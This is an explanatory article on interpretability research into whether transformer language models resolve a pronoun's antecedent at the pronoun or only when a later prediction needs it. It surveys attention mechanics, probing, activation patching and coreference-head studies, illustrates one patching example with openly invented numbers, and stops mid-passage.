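# When language models work out what a pronoun refers to: at the pronoun, or when a later prediction needs it

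## The question, and what a transformer does when it reads a pronoun

In the sentence "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself", "herself" refers to Anna. Swapping the names gives "Anna said that Maria had blamed herself", where it refers to Maria. The two sentences use the same seven words, and both names fit the gender of the pronoun, so only the word order shows which woman "herself" refers to.

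A language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector over many layers of computation. It is an open question when the model connects "herself" to the right woman. The vector for "herself" may already stand for Anna after the last layer, or it may hold little more than "some woman", with the model working out which one only if a later word depends on it.

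Linguists call "Anna" the antecedent of "herself" because it is the earlier expression that the pronoun refers back to. Coreference is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same person or thing. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes resolving coreference as making links between several ways of referring to one entity.

In English, grammar determines who "herself" refers to as soon as the word appears. A reflexive pronoun, one that ends in "-self" or "-selves", typically needs an antecedent inside its own clause. Linguists call this rule Principle A, and *Anaphoric Binding* (2021), an overview of such rules, classes "himself" as a short-distance reflexive. Anna is the subject of the clause containing "had blamed herself", and Maria is outside that clause, so "herself" refers to Anna. The rule is less strict in some other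 languages. *Language Models at the Syntax-Semantics Interface* (2025) explains that the Chinese reflexive *ziji* can refer to someone outside its own clause, so in the Chinese for "Jack knew that Mary trusted *ziji*", it can mean either Jack or Mary.

Many English pronouns are harder to resolve. Lampinen and colleagues quote a well-known pair of sentences from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of coreference: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the same sentence ending in "too small". The word that decides whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase comes after the pronoun, so a system that reads from left to right can at best guess when it reaches "it". In the sentences about Maria and Anna, the words needed to resolve "herself" come before it. These sentences are a fair test because if a model resolves any pronoun immediately, it should resolve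 one like this.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

These models are decoder-only transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For this example, we can treat each word as one token, with "Maria" at position 1 and "herself" at position 7. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, which may be hundreds or many thousands of numbers long.

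From there, every position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes an update, and adds it to the stream. So after any layer, the stream at "herself" is the sum of the embedding and the updates so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores are its prediction of the next token.

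A layer has two parts. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network, processes each position separately. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel and move information between positions. If the vector at "herself" contains information from "Anna", attention heads moved it there, either directly or through the position of another word.

### How a head copies

Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, give the standard formula. Let $x_j$ be the residual stream at the current position $j$, here "herself", and $x_i$ the stream at a position $i$ that the head might copy from. The head multiplies these vectors by matrices that it learned in training, and gets a query, a key and a value:

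$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The match between query and key determines how much weight position $i$ receives:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m \le j} \exp\left(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights add up to 1. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "herself":

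$$o_j = W_O \sum_{i \le j} \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

For example, suppose the scaled match is 5 for "Anna", 1 for "Maria" and 0 for each of the other five tokens. Then "Anna" gets about 95% of the weight and "Maria" less than 2%, so almost everything the head adds at "herself" comes from "Anna".

It may not have read much from "Anna", though. Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head copies from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies. A head could put 95% of its attention weight on "Anna" and copy only the information that Anna is a woman. Strong attention from a pronoun to its antecedent therefore doesn't show that the pronoun's vector records who the antecedent is.

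The sums in the formulas stop at $j$ because of causal masking, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025). *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of how models retrieve entities from a text, points out that in "Tim loves tea" the model therefore cannot copy "tea" back into the vector at "Tim". Likewise, the vectors at "Anna" depend only on "Maria said that Anna", so later words cannot mark her there as the person blamed. The model has to make that connection at "herself" or at a later token.

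### "Herself", layer by layer

Before the first layer, the vector at "herself" is the same in both sentences. It is only the word's embedding, plus an encoding of position 7 in some models. It can carry the information that "herself" is feminine, singular and reflexive, which is true in every sentence.

A head in the first layer could already copy from "Anna", but its keys come from bare names, so it could tell the two women apart only by name or position. About the best rule it could use is "copy from the nearest woman's name". That rule happens to give the right answer in these two sentences, which is a weakness of the example. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) has sentences where it fails, such as "The manager that the architects like doubted himself", in which the nearest noun, "architects", is the wrong one and only the structure of the sentence identifies the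 manager as the referent.

To resolve "herself" by grammar, the model first needs information about clauses and their subjects. In an early layer, a head at "Anna" can attend to "that" and record that the name opens a new clause. Another head, at "blamed", can copy in the subject of the verb. In a later layer, a head at "herself" can use a query that matches the subject of the current clause. It finds the matching key at "Anna", or at "blamed" if the name has been copied there, and writes the name into the residual stream at "herself". This is the earliest point at which the vector there could hold "Anna" for grammatical reasons, and reaching it takes at least two layers.

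Dang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, head 6 of layer 13 attends from "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary" in prompts like "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at". An attention pattern cannot show whether such a head copies the person's identity to the pronoun's position or only some property of the person.

The depth at which the copying happens also affects which layers can use the result at later words. Suppose a head in layer 13 writes "Anna" into "herself". Attention in each layer reads other positions only as they stood when that layer began, so layer 14 is the first that can use this information at the next word. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, treat this as a general limit of the architecture. Their example is the word "bank" in a story about a man who takes the day off to go fishing.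 Earlier experiments on Google's Gemma-2-9B had found that the word was still ambiguous in the shallow layers and resolved to a river bank in deeper ones. The model could still wrongly answer a question about whether the bank has an ATM, because the shallow layers at the later words had no access to what the deep layers had computed at "bank". The same problem would arise for a pronoun that a model resolves in a deep layer.

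### Eager, lazy, and the positions between

The text might continue: "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself. The one who got the blame was". The next word should be "Anna", and this is the first prediction that depends on the antecedent of "herself".

On the eager account, the model writes Anna's identity into the vector at "herself" when it reads that word, and a head at "was" only has to attend to "herself" to retrieve it. A trace of "Anna" in that vector would not be enough, because a head that spread its attention over the whole sentence would leave traces of both names. The vector has to single out Anna in the first sentence and Maria in the second, in a form that later computation can use. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) distinguishes recovering an entity's identity from reproducing its exact name in the prompt, and eager resolution requires only the identity.

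On the lazy account, the model looks up the antecedent at "was", where the prediction depends on it, rather than at "herself". Attention heads there find the verb of blaming, find that its object is a reflexive, and then find the subject of the same clause. The model can wait because a transformer keeps the vectors of every earlier position available, whereas an older recurrent network has to compress everything it has read into one state of fixed size and so must decide what to keep as it reads. Mozer and colleagues observe that a transformer often puts off selecting what is relevant until an inference requires it. At "herself", the immediate task is to predict the next token, quite possibly a full stop, and it hardly matters for that which woman the pronoun refers to.

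The same choice comes up outside grammar. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how models process stories in which people move objects between numbered boxes. The model may update the contents of all the boxes as it reads, or it may gather what it needs about one box once it reaches a query about that box.

There are many possibilities between the two accounts. At a minimum, the model's representation at "herself" contains the word's gender and number. This information comes with the embedding, so even a model that doesn't work out the referent until a later prediction needs it has this information, and it is the same in both sentences.

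A richer possibility is a pointer, which gives the antecedent's location in the text but not its identity. The content at that location is the payload. "The second name" and "the subject of this clause" would both be pointers, and studies of entity retrieval have found models using positions in roughly this way. In both of the Maria and Anna sentences, the antecedent is the second name, so the pointer "the second name" stays the same when the names are swapped, while a stored identity changes. Experimenters can test for this difference.

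The vector might also hold several candidates at once, with more weight on some than on others. Ordinary attention produces such blends. If a head's weights at "herself" were 70% on "Anna" and 20% on "Maria", the head would add a mixture in that ratio. This would be sensible for the trophy and the suitcase, since the model could keep both candidates until it reads "big" or "small". The vector could also store the candidates separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest that part of the residual stream's space is often set aside for information about tokens other than the present one. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports a similar case: in texts like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vectors at the words about Bob also represent Alice, in a separate slot for the previous entity. That study is about descriptions of people, not pronouns, but it does show that one vector can represent two entities.

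A model could also do different things with different pronouns, eager with "herself" and lazy with "it". Nothing in the architecture rules that out.

### Reading a pronoun and choosing one

Much of the research on pronouns inside language models is about how a model predicts a pronoun, rather than how it interprets one it has read. For example, a model might be given the unfinished sentence "Maria said that Anna had blamed" and predict "herself" as the next word. The computation behind that choice takes place at "blamed", when the input doesn't yet contain a pronoun.

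Choosing a pronoun can be much easier than working out who it refers to. To choose "herself" over "himself", the model needs a gender, and when the sentence mentions two women, either one supplies it. The model can therefore choose correctly every time without working out which woman blamed herself. If John replaces Maria, the model does have to favour Anna over John, but it still only uses the fact that Anna is a woman.

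A model may choose the right pronoun without identifying an antecedent, because repeating a nearby pronoun will sometimes be correct. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the choice of pronoun to two competing routes, one that copies a concept through a few heads and one that copies tokens through many. In two of the models, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, disabling the identified token-copying heads raised accuracy by 0.44 and 0.40, respectively.

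The two tasks are also separate inside the model. Once the model has chosen "herself", the word enters the text as a new token, and its vector starts from the plain embedding. Attention heads at "herself" can still retrieve whatever the model worked out at "blamed". The eager and lazy accounts differ on whether they do, and an experiment that ends with the choice cannot show which is right.

Evidence about how models read pronouns overlaps in places with evidence about how they choose them. Dang and colleagues studied how a model chooses between "them" and a singular pronoun such as "her", but their prompts already contain "he" and "her", which the model has to read. The head that links those pronouns to John and Mary accounted for around 25% of the difference in probability, though Dang and colleagues doubt that it plays a direct part in the prediction. So the way a model reads earlier pronouns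 may affect which one it chooses next, but it is still unclear how much information about a person passes through that head.

A large share of the work on choosing used GPT-2, a decoder-only transformer from OpenAI. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes, from 12 layers and 117 million parameters to 48 layers and 1.5 billion. Researchers who trace circuits (the small sets of components that carry out a given behaviour) favoured GPT-2 because OpenAI published its weights and because the smallest version is small enough to study one attention head at a time. The model is now very old, and opinions differ on how far its circuits carry over to other models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that the algorithms and types of component in small models tend to recur in larger ones, while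 *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit research, warns that a model as weak as GPT-2 small may rely on mechanisms qualitatively different from those in stronger models.

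## What each account predicts, and which tests separate them

Training rewards a language model for giving a high probability to the token that comes next. The arguments for eager and lazy resolution are therefore mostly about which one would help the model predict that token, and what resources it would use.

### Why a model might look up the antecedent at once

The word right after a pronoun often depends on who the pronoun refers to. In "Tom is a pilot and Anna is a surgeon. On Monday she", the next word is more likely to be "operated" than "flew", and the model has to predict it at "she". It has to link "she" to Anna and Anna to her job before its last layer at that position. So even a model that used each position only to predict the next word would benefit from resolving such pronouns immediately.

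On the eager account, later positions can also reuse the result. Suppose the text about Maria and Anna returns to the blame several times over a page. The model searches once, and each later position only needs to attend to "herself". On the lazy account, the model repeats the search each time.

The model's depth also limits the search at "was", because each step depends on the one before and so has to happen in a later layer. The model then has to make its prediction with the layers that remain. If the vector at "herself" already identifies Anna, the model can retrieve that information at "was" in one step, which leaves more layers for using it. This advantage is smaller if the model resolves "herself" only in a deep layer, as with "bank" in the fishing story.

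### Why a model might wait

The model loses no information by waiting to resolve the pronoun, because it can still attend to the names later. If nothing later depends on who blamed herself, waiting also avoids unnecessary computation.

*All for One* (2025), a study of mental arithmetic in language models, finds that information from the tokens of a sum moves to the last token in a few middle layers, and that the calculation specific to that sum then happens at that token. This works even for sums like A+B+C, which suggests that the model doesn't need to add A and B early and store the result at B. The comparison with pronouns is loose, because a pronoun's antecedent often helps predict the next token, while a partial sum rarely does.

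Storing the antecedent also takes up room in a vector of fixed length, which the model needs for predicting the next token as well. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested whether these two uses get in each other's way. They added an extra position after every token, so that the model could make its prediction there and keep the token's own position for information that later tokens would read. Across five sizes, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, this lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068. (The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.)

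Part of that gain came from the extra computation. When Monea and colleagues gave a model the same extra position but made it do both jobs there, the separated design was still better by only about 0.02. So the two jobs compete, though not by much at these sizes.

The best argument for resolving pronouns later is that some can't be resolved when they appear, like the "it" that could be the trophy or the suitcase. Because of causal masking, the model can't change the vector at "it" after reading "big", so every later position would have to ignore or override a wrong guess. This argument doesn't apply to "herself" in the sentences about Maria and Anna.

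### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

If the vector at "herself" does single out Anna, it isn't obvious how training would have put that information there, since the next token is probably a full stop. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why a model might compute something at one position that is useful at a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the present prediction because later predictions may need it. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the information that best serves the present prediction is also what later predictions need, so the model doesn't prepare for them separately.

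Anna's identity would be a breadcrumb in "On Monday she", because it helps the model predict the next word, "operated". The token after "herself" is a full stop, which her identity probably does little to predict, so there it looks more like something the model would have to pre-cache.

The two explanations correspond to different parts of the training signal. Training adjusts a model's parameters by following the gradient of the loss, which Wu and colleagues split up by position:

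$$\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the parameters as used at position $i$. The parameters are the same at every position, but the formula separates their effects by position. Terms with $j = i$ train a position to predict its own next token, and terms with $j > i$ train it to be useful to later positions. In "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself. The one who got the blame was", "herself" is at position 7 and "was" is at position 15, so the term with $i = 7$ and $j = 15$ directly rewards storing Anna at "herself".

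Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms where $j > i$, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can leave breadcrumbs, but its training does not favor pre-caching, so the gap between its loss and a normal model's loss measures how much pre-caching helps.

The first test used an artificial task designed to need pre-caching. The model reads a series of random numbers and usually repeats the current one, but with probability $p$ it must instead give the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can do this if each position computes its own sine in the first layer and a later position adds them up in the second. Computing all ten sines only when the sum is needed is much harder. At $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the sines would never be used, yet the normal model still learned to compute them. Its loss on the paper's scale was 0.096, compared with 1.10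 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

The effect in ordinary language was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design from scratch on texts of up to 64 tokens. The normal model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that the normal model got from using them. The myopic model did better than the normal one at the start of a text, then fell behind as the text grew longer.

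That is decent evidence that small models get most of what they need from breadcrumbs, but an average over all tokens is a poor guide to pronouns. Few tokens depend on who a pronoun refers to, so the average gap could be small even if the gap is large at the word after "The one who got the blame was". Wu and colleagues also found that the gap grew with model size in Pythia, a family of open models, which they tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger.

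Wu and colleagues also measured how much storing information for later positions worsens next-token prediction. They trained a model to predict only the next token, while a frozen normal model supplied the vectors for all earlier positions. The trained model didn't have to store anything for later, and its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the normal model's. Monea and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.02 from separation itself, although their methods and data differ. Limited room therefore seems a weak reason for a small model to resolve a pronoun only when a later prediction needs it.

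A small myopia gap doesn't favour the lazy account either. The eager and lazy accounts disagree about whether information is present at a position, while pre-caching and breadcrumbs are explanations of why it is there. A model that only left breadcrumbs could still resolve "she" eagerly wherever the next word depends on who "she" refers to.

The antecedent could also reach the pronoun's position in a third way, which Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute something where that helps, it may compute it elsewhere too. A model that learned to look up antecedents at "she", where they help predict the next word, might also look them up at "herself", even if they don't help there.

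Rofin and colleagues tested their account on a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, but the model represents them anyway. The researchers estimated how much each part of the training signal had pushed the model towards representing these squares. The 95% confidence intervals were 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching, and −4.69 to 2.74 for direct learning from the next move, only the last of which includes zero. Circuit sharing probably contributed more to these representations than pre-caching did, but we can't infer from a board game whether the same is true for pronouns.

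### Tests that tell the accounts apart

To establish eager resolution, we need to show both that the model encodes the antecedent's identity at the pronoun and that this information influences what it writes. The first alone is not enough, because the model might never use the information. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) similarly counts a model as planning for a future token only if an internal feature both encodes that token and influences the model's output.

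Probing can give evidence that the vector at a pronoun encodes its antecedent. A researcher collects the vectors at "herself" from many sentences, trains a probe, a small classifier, to tell from the vector alone whether the antecedent is Anna or Maria, and then tests it on new sentences. Wu and colleagues warn that a probe can overstate what a model has computed if the probe learns to do the task itself, and that its score may mean little without a baseline. A useful baseline here is "Maria said that Anna had blamed everyone". If a probe can identify Anna just as easily at "everyone", the model probably tracks the subject of the clause even when there is no pronoun to resolve.

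Activation patching shows whether the model uses the vector. The researcher runs the model on "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself" and saves the vector at "herself" after some layer. They then run the model on the same sentence with the names swapped, replacing the vector at "herself" after that layer with the saved one. If the answer to a follow-up question moves from Maria towards Anna, the saved vector carried information about Anna that later computation could use.

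This swap cannot distinguish a pointer from lazy resolution, because the pointer "the second name" is the same in both sentences. The donor sentence "Anna, who admires Maria, had blamed herself" can, because its antecedent is the first name. Patching the vector at its "herself" into "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself" should leave the answer as Anna if the vector stores her identity, but change it to Maria if the vector stores "the first name". Neither patch would change a pointer such as "the subject of this clause", so that kind of pointer is hard to distinguish from a vector that stores no answer.

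Attention knockout stops one token from attending to another. To stop "herself" from attending to "Anna", the researcher sets their query-key score to minus infinity, which makes that attention weight zero and redistributes the attention among the other tokens. Blocking attention from "herself" to both names should hurt an eager model's later answer and make little difference to a lazy one's. Blocking attention to both names from the later tokens, from the full stop to "was", should hurt the lazy model's answer and make little difference to the eager one's.

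| Test | Eager | Lazy | Pointer ("first name" or "second name") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe "herself" for the antecedent | Finds the identity, which changes when the names swap | Does no better than at a control word | Finds the position but not the identity |
| Patch "herself" between the two running sentences | Answer moves to the donor's antecedent | No change | No change |
| Patch in "herself" from "Anna, who admires Maria, had blamed herself" | Answer stays Anna | Answer stays Anna | Answer moves to Maria |
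| Block "herself" from attending to the names | Answer gets worse | Little change | Answer gets worse if the pointer came from the names |
| Block later words from attending to the names | Answer mostly survives | Answer gets much worse | Answer gets much worse |

One complication with the last row is that a model could represent Anna as the answer at "was" and still need to attend to "Anna" to copy the exact name. A yes-or-no question, such as "Was it Anna who got the blame?", avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to produce a name.

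### A patching example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher patches "herself" after layer 15 of a model and looks at which word the model predicts after "The one who got the blame was". The probabilities below are invented.

| Run | Probability of "Anna" | Probability of "Maria" | Log-probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor: "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself" | 0.64 | 0.08 | 2.08 |
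| Recipient: "Anna said that Maria had blamed herself" | 0.10 | 0.50 | −1.61 |
| Recipient with the donor's "herself" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

The last column is

$$D = \log p(\text{Anna}) - \log p(\text{Maria})$$

using natural logarithms. It is positive when the model prefers Anna. Taking the difference means that a patch which merely makes both names less likely, in the same proportion, has no effect on $D$.

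The patch moved $D$ from −1.61 to 0.41. To see how much of the full distance that is, divide by the difference between the donor and the recipient:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{recipient}}}{D_{\text{donor}} - D_{\text{recipient}}} = \frac{0.41 + 1.61}{2.08 + 1.61} \approx 0.55$$

Changing one vector produced 55% of the effect of swapping the names. A purely lazy model should give an effect near zero, while a purely eager one could give close to 100%, but only if the researcher chose the right layer. The 55% would fit a model that stores Anna as the referent at "herself" and also attends to the names again from "was".

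The researcher would normally repeat this at every layer. The patch has no effect before the first layer, because the embedding of "herself" is the same in both sentences. If the effect appears after layer 12 and fades after layer 20, the model probably stored the antecedent in the vector around layer 12, and later positions had mostly retrieved it by layer 20.

### What can go wrong

Gender cues are the easiest way to get a false positive. If the sentence is about John and Anna, "herself" identifies Anna without any lookup, so a probe can score perfectly using only the word's embedding. Using two women's names in the sentence removes this cue.

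Name order is harder to control for. The antecedent is the nearer name in both running sentences, so a head that always copies the nearest name would pass the probing test and the patch between the two sentences without resolving the pronoun. Sentences like "Maria, who admires Anna, had blamed herself" reveal such a head, because the nearest name is not the antecedent. A fair set of sentences puts each woman in each role equally often and makes the antecedent the first name as often as the second.

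Information also moves between neighbouring tokens. By the time the model reads "herself", it may have copied information about Anna to "blamed", so it could still get that information with attention to the names blocked. The researcher can also block later words from attending to "had" and "blamed", but this removes information about who did what, which the model needs to answer the question.

Information about the antecedent can also move to a later token after the pronoun. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which looks for signs that models plan their output, found a similar shift in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Activation patching showed that causal influence moved from the last word of a line to the newline after it at around layer 30. If a model moved information about Anna from "herself" to the full stop in the same way, patching "herself" in a late layer would have no effect, and a researcher could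 wrongly conclude that the model had not resolved the pronoun there. Patching the full stop as well would help the researcher avoid this mistake.

Finally, other components can compensate for a blocked one. Suppose a model normally reads the antecedent from "herself", but can read it from "was" if "herself" doesn't provide it. Blocking either route alone might barely change the answer, even if blocking both makes it wrong. A knockout with no effect therefore shows only that the model can do without that route, and the model may still normally use it. A large effect can also mislead, since the knockout may have put the model into a state that never occurred in training. Blocking attention to an unimportant word such as "said" gives some idea of how much damage any blocking does.

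### An example from human neurons

Neuroscientists have used a related design on people. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024) recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while epilepsy patients read short texts. The patients already had electrodes in their brains as part of their treatment. PsyPost's *Concept cells and pronouns* gives the number of patients as 22. The researchers' public dataset covers 49 sessions, 392 electrodes and 307 units. A unit is either one neuron or a group of neurons that the recording could not separate.

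The researchers first showed each patient pictures of familiar people and characters to find concept cells, neurons that respond to one individual, such as Shrek. The patient then read a sentence that introduced two characters, such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant", followed by one with a pronoun, such as "He ordered a drink". Finally, the patient answered a question about who had performed the action.

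The Shrek cell responded to Shrek's name and became active again at "he" when "he" meant Shrek. The study included texts without Shrek to test whether the cell responded to any male pronoun. ScienceAlert's *Pronouns are closely linked to names in our brains, study finds* reports that "he" did not activate the cell in those texts. When the cell was more active at the pronoun, the patient was more likely to give the correct answer later.

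Some texts introduced two characters of the same gender, so "he" could mean either, and the patients chose which one they had pictured. The Shrek cell responded more strongly to Shrek's name, before the pronoun appeared, on trials where the patient later chose him. Self told ScienceAlert that this difference could come from chance fluctuations or from a preference for one of the characters.

In the texts with a definite answer, gender alone was enough to determine who the pronoun referred to. Dijksterhuis and colleagues also recorded the cells without changing their activity, so the link between the cells' response at the pronoun and the patient's answer is a correlation. A patient who was paying more attention might have had both a stronger response and a better chance of answering correctly.

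## Attention from pronouns to their antecedents

Researchers have found heads whose attention runs from pronouns to antecedents, and these heads are the main observation behind the eager account.

Some early evidence came from machine translation. *Mind the GAP* (2018), which introduced a collection of ambiguous pronouns, used a translation model's attention weights to choose between candidate names, picking whichever name attended most to the pronoun. The useful attention weights came from a few heads in the deep layers, and these heads differed between models. This method can't work in a decoder-only model when the name comes before the pronoun, because earlier words can't attend to later ones.

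### A coreference head in BERT

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured attention from the later expression back to the earlier one, which is the more natural direction. BERT is an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words. It has 12 layers of 12 heads. Its tokens can attend to words on both sides, so unlike a decoder-only model, BERT can already use the later word "big" at the "it" that means either the trophy or the suitcase.

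The researchers used each of the 144 heads as a classifier, with no further training. For each word, they took the head's prediction to be the other word it attended to most. They tested the heads on texts from CoNLL-2012, cut to 128 tokens each, in which annotators had marked the expressions that refer to the same thing. A prediction was correct if the main word of an expression attended most to the main word of any of its antecedents.

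The best head was head 4 of layer 5. The table gives its accuracy in percent next to three simple methods.

| Method | Pronouns | Proper nouns | Other nouns | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest other expression | 29 | 29 | 19 | 27 |
| Nearest expression with the same main word | 47 | 67 | 40 | 52 |
| Four hand-written rules | 70 | 77 | 60 | 69 |
| BERT's best head | 64 | 73 | 58 | 65 |

The hand-written rules check for an identical expression, then for the same main word, then for a match in number, gender and person, and finally accept any expression. They choose the nearest expression that passes the earliest rule any expression can pass. On pronouns they beat the BERT head by 6 points, so a head could reach 64% by matching words and simple features, without using grammar to find the antecedent.

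The second row also shows that the scoring is lenient. For a pronoun, "the same main word" means the same pronoun, so linking each "she" to the nearest other "she" is right 47% of the time. An attention head that did this would attend to a coreferent word but not to a name, and the earlier "she" might hold no information about who "she" is for the head to copy.

The scoring also doesn't measure how much attention the top word received. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of BERT's attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. Clark and colleagues think heads attend to this token when their function doesn't apply, and the scoring excludes it when picking the top word. A head can therefore be counted as correct even if it gives the antecedent only a small share of its attention.

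A model can also predict missing words well without such a head. *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) trained relatives of BERT in which half or all of the heads had to attend mostly in fixed patterns. Some of these models predicted missing words better than the ordinary version, yet none of their heads did well on Clark and colleagues' coreference test.

### Coreference heads in decoder-only models

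Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, found a similar head in GPT-2 small. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", the head attended strongly from "She" to "nurse", while from "He" it attended more to "doctor". The sentence doesn't settle who either pronoun refers to, so the attention apparently reflected stereotypes about the two jobs. Vig used the example to illustrate a visualization tool and gave no accuracy score.

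A year later, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, tested whether heads like this affect what GPT-2 predicts. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They measured

$$y = \frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})}$$

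and then replaced "she" with "he". In GPT-2 small this raised the ratio by 25% on average. That figure comes from 87 of 160 sentences, because the researchers dropped those where the swap had a negative or very small effect. Over all 160, the increase was about 12%.

To isolate the effect of attention, they left "she" in the text but gave a head the attention weights it would have had at "he". Any change in $y$ then had to come from where that head attended at the pronoun. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect, and changing 10 heads together had as much effect as changing all 144. In one example, head 10 of layer 5, which Vig had found earlier, attended to the stereotypical candidate, and head 6 of layer 4 attended to the other candidate. Head 8 of layer 5 attended to the words just after the stereotypical candidate.

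This is better evidence than a picture of attention weights, because it shows that attention from a pronoun to its possible antecedents influences how the text continues. But it only slightly supports the eager account. When two continuations differ starting at their first word, the model chooses between them at the pronoun, which is then the last position, so both accounts lead to the same prediction.

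The nurse example is more informative. Both continuations begin with "was", so the model chooses between "caring" and "screaming" one word after the pronoun. If attention at "she" affects that choice, a later position must have used something the heads had copied to "she". Vig and colleagues' averages don't separate sentences of this type from the rest. Even in the nurse example, the copied information could be something general about nurses, such as that they look after people, rather than a record that "she" is the nurse.

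The head that Dang and colleagues found in Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, has the same kind of pattern. They also found two heads in layer 23 that attend to candidate antecedents, but those act before the pronoun appears, when the model is choosing it.

### Why a large attention weight is weak evidence

Suppose a head at "herself" gives nearly all its weight to the antecedent. In "Maria said that Anna had blamed herself" it copies from "Anna", and with the names swapped it copies from "Maria". The difference between what it adds to the vector at "herself" in the two sentences is then roughly

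$$W_O W_V \left(x_{\text{Anna}} - x_{\text{Maria}}\right)$$

where the two $x$ vectors are the residual streams at the antecedents. If the value and output matrices keep only what the names have in common, such as "woman" or "subject of the clause", this difference is close to zero. The head has then found the right woman both times and left nothing at "herself" that distinguishes her from the other. The attention weights don't appear in the expression at all, since they are about the same in both sentences.

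The weight may not even show which word contributed most. A head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a long vector with a small weight can contribute more than a short one with a large weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raises this problem for earlier studies of attention, including Clark and colleagues'. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports that in GPT-2, words that receive little attention can have much longer value vectors. It gives the example of a vector of length 20 with a weight of 0.1, whose contribution has length 2, twice that of a vector of length 1 that receives all the attention.

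In deeper layers, it is also less clear what a head is copying from, because information has already moved between words. A head could copy information about Anna from the word "blamed" while giving almost no attention weight to her name. Head 8 of layer 5 in GPT-2 similarly attends to the words after a candidate antecedent.

Finally, later layers may not use what the head has copied. To find out, researchers have to change the attention and see whether the model's output changes.

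### Forcing translation models to attend

Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, measured and changed attention in two translation models. In both models, an encoder reads the English text and a decoder writes the translation. OPUS-MT, which translates English to German, has 6 layers of 8 heads. Meta's multilingual NLLB-200, in a version with about 600 million parameters, has 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each. The researchers trained both models further to also read earlier sentences.

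Translation into German is a good test of pronouns because "it" becomes *sie* if it refers to a lamp (*die Lampe*) and *er* if it refers to a table (*der Tisch*). The models scored ready-made translations that differed only in the pronoun, and got a point when they scored the correct one highest.

The researchers then took one head at a time and forced its weight from the pronoun to the antecedent to a chosen value $C$, either 0.01 or 0.99. When the antecedent is a single token, they do this by replacing its query-key score with

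$$\tilde{H} = \log\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\sum_{k}\exp(H_k)\right)$$

where the sum runs over the scores of all the other tokens. At $C = 0.99$ the antecedent gets 99 times as much weight as the rest together, and the other tokens keep their relative shares.

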